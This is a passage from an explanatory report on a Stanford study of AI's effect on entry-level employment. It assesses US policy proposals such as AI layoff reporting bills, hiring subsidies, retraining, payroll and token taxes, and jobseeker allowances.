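| All 100 | 80 of 100 | – | 80 |
| All 100, and employers add ten posts | 90 of 100 | – | 90 |

When the first 40 graduates take the course, their chance of a job rises from 80% to 100%, and everyone else's falls to 67%. Once all 100 have taken it, everyone's chance is 80% again, and they have all paid the fee. Each of them was still right to take it, because anyone who didn't would have had a lower chance of a job than those who did.

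In the hiring experiment by Stephany and colleagues, recruiters had to choose one CV from each pair, so whenever AI skills won someone an interview, another candidate lost one. The experiment shows that AI skills help people compete, but it can't show whether they lead to more hiring.

In 2023, Freelancer.com gave some members a tool that wrote tailored cover letters. Cui and colleagues found that access to the tool made letters better tailored and may have raised the chance of a reply by about 5%. But as good letters became common, employers paid less attention to them, and the link between a tailored letter and a reply weakened by about half. Employers relied more on applicants' work histories, which favours people who already have one. The total number of people hired did not change. People who spent longer editing the tool's drafts got more offers, so a graduate who uses AI to write a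 letter may benefit from rewriting it.

Better preparation can raise the total if it makes employers hire beginners they would otherwise have turned down. The accounting firm in the earlier example rejected a graduate because her work while training would be worth $100,000, and the firm needed $105,000 to break even. If her preparation made that work worth $10,000 more, the firm would create a post for her without taking one from anyone else. Graduates also add to the total when they start a business that survives or move into an occupation that is short of staff.

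More broadly, the advisers say that new work will appear. Brynjolfsson told McKinsey that "wages and employment grew even as new technologies came along", and Chow thinks companies are realising that they need young people in order to grow and to replace workers who retire. Young people's employment has grown in less exposed occupations, which is some evidence for this, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that moves into such work have not fully offset the decline in exposed jobs.

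History gives good reason to doubt that a whole generation is doomed, but it is less reassuring about the next few years, because new kinds of work can take a long time to appear and may go first to experienced workers. If jobs that suit Chang appear in 2029, she will be competing for them with three more years of graduates.

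## Policy proposals linked to the study

American politicians, companies and think tanks have suggested many ways to create more entry-level jobs or help the people who miss out on them. Most of these proposals address the same concern as the Stanford study but don't draw on it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose no policies in the August 2026 revision, and many of the proposals now discussed alongside it were made earlier.

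### Who cites the study

Anthropic (2026) cites the 2025 version at the start of its June economic policy framework. The company describes the finding fairly, as weaker employment growth for entry-level workers in the most exposed occupations. The study is part of the reason for Anthropic's concern, but the company's recommendations, which include wage insurance, tax credits and training grants, rest on other research. Anthropic sells AI and would presumably rather see governments compensate workers than restrict its product, although it says it would support rules on the pace of displacement if unemployment reached about 10%.

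Groups with quite different politics have also used the study. *Learning by Doing*, a September 2025 blog post from the conservative think tank AEI, used the 13% figure to warn about what young people would no longer learn on the job. On the left, the Economic Security Project's *Ideas for Shared Economic Prosperity in the AI Transition* correctly gives the November 2025 figure as a 16% relative decline, but uses it to support the claim that AI may be "displacing entry-level workers". That wording suggests people losing their jobs, whereas the Stanford researchers later traced the gap mainly to reduced hiring.

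Policy discussion in Congress is less directly linked to the study. At a Senate hearing on 29 July 2026, Liya Palagashvili of the Mercatus Center said the data on young workers in exposed fields pointed to weaker recruitment, not dismissals, and that the slowdown may partly predate generative AI. The Stanford researchers say something similar, but Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) doesn't report her naming their study. Erika McEntarfer co-wrote the SIEPR brief, which discusses the study but recommends no specific measure. She later praised a bill by Senator Mark Kelly for the help it would give workers "from those just starting out to those displaced mid-career", according to Kelly's *Leaders and Stakeholders Support for the Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

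Governments elsewhere had less domestic evidence to cite. In *AI and Labor Markets* (October 2025), Chandar reported knowing of only two relevant studies of employment outside the United States, one from Britain and one from Denmark, and their findings differed.

### "We Must Act Now"

Brynjolfsson's most prominent policy effort is a statement he organised with Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. According to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), more than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Lichtenberg (2026) reported that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed. The organisers released the statement on 13 July, a month before the revision.

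Associated Press' *Hundreds of economists say ‘we must act now’ on AI’s economic impact* (2026) noted that the statement is four sentences long. The signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in much less time. They mention large-scale job displacement as a risk and major gains in living standards as an opportunity. They ask economists, policymakers and technology leaders to understand the economics of such AI and to build "the incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would steer it towards complementing people.

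The statement does not draw on the Stanford study, which would have given it little support. The study describes what happened on American payrolls up to 2026, while the statement is about what far more capable AI could do later. Poets&Quants' *Dozens of B-School Profs Warn ‘We Must Act Now’* (2026) points out that the statement also contains no policy prescriptions. Governments could not use it to choose between subsidising apprenticeships and taxing AI, for example. The lack of prescriptions helps explain how Brynjolfsson, Deming and Humlum could all sign it while disagreeing about the cause of the gap.

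Korinek, who is on leave at Anthropic, argues that "waiting for certainty means arriving too late". That is a good reason to start on things that take years to build, such as better statistics, but a weaker one for adopting a subsidy now, since a government could introduce one fairly quickly once it knew more.

### The monthly indicators

Brynjolfsson told McKinsey that companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars to make AI more capable, while very little went into understanding how it would affect jobs and incomes. His lab's Canaries Dashboard is a small attempt to correct that. The national survey data that the researchers used as a check covered only the period up to 2024, so a legislator relying on it in the summer of 2026 would have been using labour market data that was two years old.

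A government could go further and tie spending to the dashboard, for example by funding more apprenticeships whenever employment of young workers in the most exposed quintile had fallen by 10%. The authors haven't suggested this, and at present it would be a bad idea. The fall to June 2026 was 12% or 8%, depending on whether the researchers filled in missing job titles, so whether the programme started would have depended on that choice. ADP also controls the underlying records, and its clients are not typical of the country's employers.

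Chandar signed a letter to the Department of Labor because he thought good data should be available to everyone, not only to researchers with industry partners.

He also suggested an experiment to establish cause, which a dashboard cannot do. An AI company could offer discounts to randomly chosen firms and compare their hiring with that of other firms over months or years. If the firms offered discounts used more AI and then hired fewer beginners than the others, AI would be the likely reason. The experiment would ideally have started when the tools were new, but it could still show how further adoption affects hiring. It would also cost very little compared with most of the programmes that depend on the answer.

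### Reporting duties

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill on 5 November 2025. Warner's press release, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost* (2025), describes it as a requirement to report layoffs. Layoff reports would miss most of a change in employment that comes from reduced hiring.

The *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act*, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, would require listed companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department each quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or begun retraining substantially because of AI. They would also report posts occupied in the previous quarter that they had decided not to refill because AI now did the work. The department would publish the results and decide which large private companies would also have to report.

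The bill would require an employer to report a post left empty because a language model had taken over its tasks, as when a junior analyst is promoted and not replaced. It would not require a report from a growing company that would once have added ten junior posts and now adds none. Nearly half of the Stanford shortfall is growth that never happened, so even accurate reports would miss that part. The bill also asks for industry codes but not for workers' ages or occupations. Unless the department added those questions, nobody could tell whether the lost posts were entry-level.

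The main objection is that companies may not know, or may not say, whether AI was the reason for layoffs. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, a review of six bills, questions whether anyone can attribute layoffs to AI reliably. A company might blame AI for cuts caused by over-hiring, because that sounds more modern, or keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity. One reply is to ask about things people can observe. Anthropic recommends collecting data on how much firms use AI, and Palagashvili wants the government to link firms' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages. Researchers could then compare firms that use AI with firms that don't, without asking managers to guess whether AI caused a layoff.

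The U.S. House companion to the Hawley–Warner bill, the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026), followed on 18 June 2026. Neither chamber had passed its version by 3 August, when Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed both as introduced.

The AI Workforce PREPARE Act, which Senators Jim Banks and John Hickenlooper promoted at the July hearing, had got no further. It would add questions about AI to federal surveys, set up a research hub in the Labor Department and track how workers move between jobs that AI affects. It would also make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, which has the same weakness as the Hawley–Warner reports. The surveys are more promising. They would be worth having, along with wage records that list occupations, which Palagashvili also requested, even if AI turned out not to be the cause, because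 they would help show what was.

### Paying employers to take beginners

A subsidy for junior jobs is the most direct answer to reduced hiring. The accounting firm in the earlier example expected to lose $5,000 by training a graduate whom a rival might then hire away, so a subsidy of just over $5,000 would change its decision.

This assumes the obstacle is the cost of training a beginner. It doesn't much matter whether that cost rose because AI took over the routine work or because remote managers find supervision harder. But a small payment won't persuade a firm with too few clients to hire anyone.

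Employers still hire many beginners, and a subsidy for junior hires would also cover those they would have hired anyway. Suppose employers would fill 80 junior posts without the subsidy, and a payment of $6,000 per junior persuades them to add ten. The government would pay $540,000 for 90 juniors, or $54,000 for each extra job. Paying only for hires above last year's number would reduce the cost to $6,000 per extra job. But a firm that had halved its intake last year could then collect money for restoring it, while a firm that had maintained its intake would get nothing.

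Some tax credits that sound similar would do less for beginners. Anthropic suggests credits for companies that keep existing workers and move them into substantially different roles when they adopt AI. It acknowledges that such schemes can prop up unproductive firms and invite fraud. A company that fills its new roles with existing staff also has fewer openings for graduates, which could make the problem worse in a low-hire, low-fire market.

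The AI Workforce Training Act, a House bill, would refund 30% of what a company spends on AI training, up to $2,500 per employee per year. Over two years, the refund could exactly cover the accounting firm's expected loss, but only if nearly $17,000 of the firm's existing spending on the graduate counted as AI training.

Apprenticeships tie funding to training. Brookings' *To save entry-level jobs from AI, look to the medical residency model* argues for a version of Molly Kinder's proposal, prompted by warnings from the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic about junior jobs. American hospitals get public money to train residents, mostly through Medicare, which sets a precedent for sharing the cost. But every future doctor must complete a residency to be licensed, while an employer can hire a marketing manager who never did one. The problem of employers poaching workers trained elsewhere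 would therefore remain unless the public paid for much of the training.

### Education and retraining

Brynjolfsson told McKinsey that he wanted public investment in education and training, but he didn't give a sum or describe a programme. His theory that AI replaces codified knowledge suggests that supervised practice would be a better investment than more classroom teaching, which would give graduates more of what employers no longer need from them.

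Anthropic's review describes results for traditional government retraining as mixed, but reports significant income gains from shorter programmes tied to particular employers and sectors. These programmes train people for existing vacancies, while others rely on forecasts of demand, which have sometimes been badly wrong. The Financial Times' *Pity the policymakers in the AI jobs tsunami* recalls the "coal to code" courses that promised to turn unemployed American miners into entry-level programmers, whose jobs now look most exposed to AI.

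Chandar says he doesn't know which jobs to steer people towards. It is unclear, for example, whether a receptionist and a software developer should both retrain as nurses. An occupation may be short of staff because of licensing rules or because people dislike the work, and retraining courses don't fix either problem. GovAI adds that pilot programmes and grants may not grow fast enough if AI's effects arrive quickly.

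Retraining makes most sense if demand has shifted permanently from one kind of work to another, whether or not AI caused the shift. In an ordinary hiring slump, it mostly changes who gets the available jobs, and graduates who retrain might see their old field recover before they finish. Courses linked to employers are safer because they start only once an employer has vacancies, but they are limited by the number of employers willing to take part.

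### Taxes on labour and AI

American employers pay payroll taxes on wages but not on software. For a junior employee earning $60,000, these taxes add $4,590 to the employer's costs. An AI system that could do the same work for $62,000 would therefore be cheaper than the employee, though it would be more expensive without the taxes. A government could remove this difference in tax treatment by taxing wages less or AI more. Brookings lists proposals of both kinds, including a tax on tokens.

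The payroll tax cut in this proposal would make beginners cheaper to employ whatever is holding back their hiring, though it would reduce government revenue. The token tax would help only if employers are choosing between juniors and AI, and it would fall equally on an agent that replaces a junior and on one that helps a junior learn. A supporter could still defend the tax as a way to raise money, but that argument doesn't depend on the tax saving junior jobs.

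Senator Mark Kelly's *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share* (2026) describes a federal trust fund, paid for by the companies that benefit most from AI, to support workers, jobseekers and communities. Its backers say it would finance training, paid work that carries a credential and a stronger safety net. Kelly introduced the bill in September 2026, after the study's revision, but the timing doesn't show that the revision led to the bill. Most of the spending would help people who can't find work, whatever the reason. The objection is that AI companies would be paying for damage they didn't do if remote work or a slump caused the employment gap. One reply is that they can afford it, but that is an argument about fair taxation in general.

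In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026), a Texas congressman, proposes taxing AI to fund a mass employment programme because he expects unemployment on the scale of the Great Depression. The Stanford study does not support that forecast, since its first finding is that there is no widespread job loss.

Other tax proposals depend little on the study's findings. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* would tax investment income more like wages. In *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) examine scenarios in which owners of capital take a larger share of national income. A government that relies heavily on taxing wages has to plan for that possibility even if AI does not reduce entry-level employment.

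### Income support

Much of the safety net is for people who have lost a job. American unemployment insurance generally requires recent earnings, so graduates who have never worked do not qualify. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that benefits let laid-off workers look for a job that suits their skills instead of taking the first one available. Graduates who end up working in restaurants could also benefit from more time to find a suitable job.

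Wage insurance also does little for beginners. Someone who loses a $60,000 job and takes one at $45,000 might receive half the difference, or $7,500 a year, for a limited time. A graduate who becomes a cashier because they can't find a first accounting job has no earlier salary to insure. Third Way would restrict the payments to people over a certain age, which would also exclude beginners. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends pilots because it thinks the policy makes sense under very different forecasts. Anthropic cites American research suggesting that wage insurance pays for itself, and less encouraging results from Canada and Germany.

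In *Resilient by Design*, Marinescu proposes two schemes. One would give workers displaced by AI longer benefits, retraining and wage insurance. The other would pay everyone a small dividend from a tax on the digital sector.

| Measure | Helps a graduate who has never had a job | Requires someone to show that AI was the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Longer unemployment insurance | Usually not | No |
| Wage insurance | No | Only if the law limits it to AI |
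| Marinescu's insurance for displaced workers | No | Yes |
| Marinescu's dividend | Yes | No |
| Jobseeker allowance | Probably | No |

The jobseeker allowance comes from an unemployment insurance bill that Senator Michael Bennet (2025) and others introduced in July 2025, a month before the Stanford study came out. According to BillTrack50, it would pay unemployed jobseekers $250 a week from 2027, and more when unemployment is high, even if regular unemployment insurance doesn't cover them. The allowance wasn't designed for AI, but it fits the study's finding better than most measures that mention AI.

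The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* warns against singling out early-career workers for help when mid-career workers may turn out to need it more. It favours general programmes such as unemployment insurance. But these programmes still have to include people with no work history, or they will neglect early-career workers in favour of more experienced ones.

Critics of an allowance may worry that it would discourage people from looking for work. Anthropic cites evidence that extended benefits had little such effect during the Great Recession and the pandemic, though those studies mostly covered people who had lost jobs. Few graduates would be tempted to give up on a salary for $250 a week.

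The political objection to direct income support may be harder to answer. Bruenig's *AI could destroy the labor market* (2026) reports a poll in which 54% of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, and only 17% favoured direct income support. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* also prefers job creation, and objects that universal payments go to everyone regardless of need.

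Several plans would start only when unemployment rises. A bill that Senator Ron Wyden introduced on 23 October 2026 would let people claim unemployment benefits for 52 weeks, twice the usual time, if unemployment rose sharply, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). Anthropic proposes paying people who can't find a first job after a documented search, but lists this among its measures for unemployment of about 10%. The overall rate was 4.1% in June 2026. Young people shut out of AI-exposed occupations may find other work, so the employment gap in the Stanford study could keep widening for years without triggering either plan.
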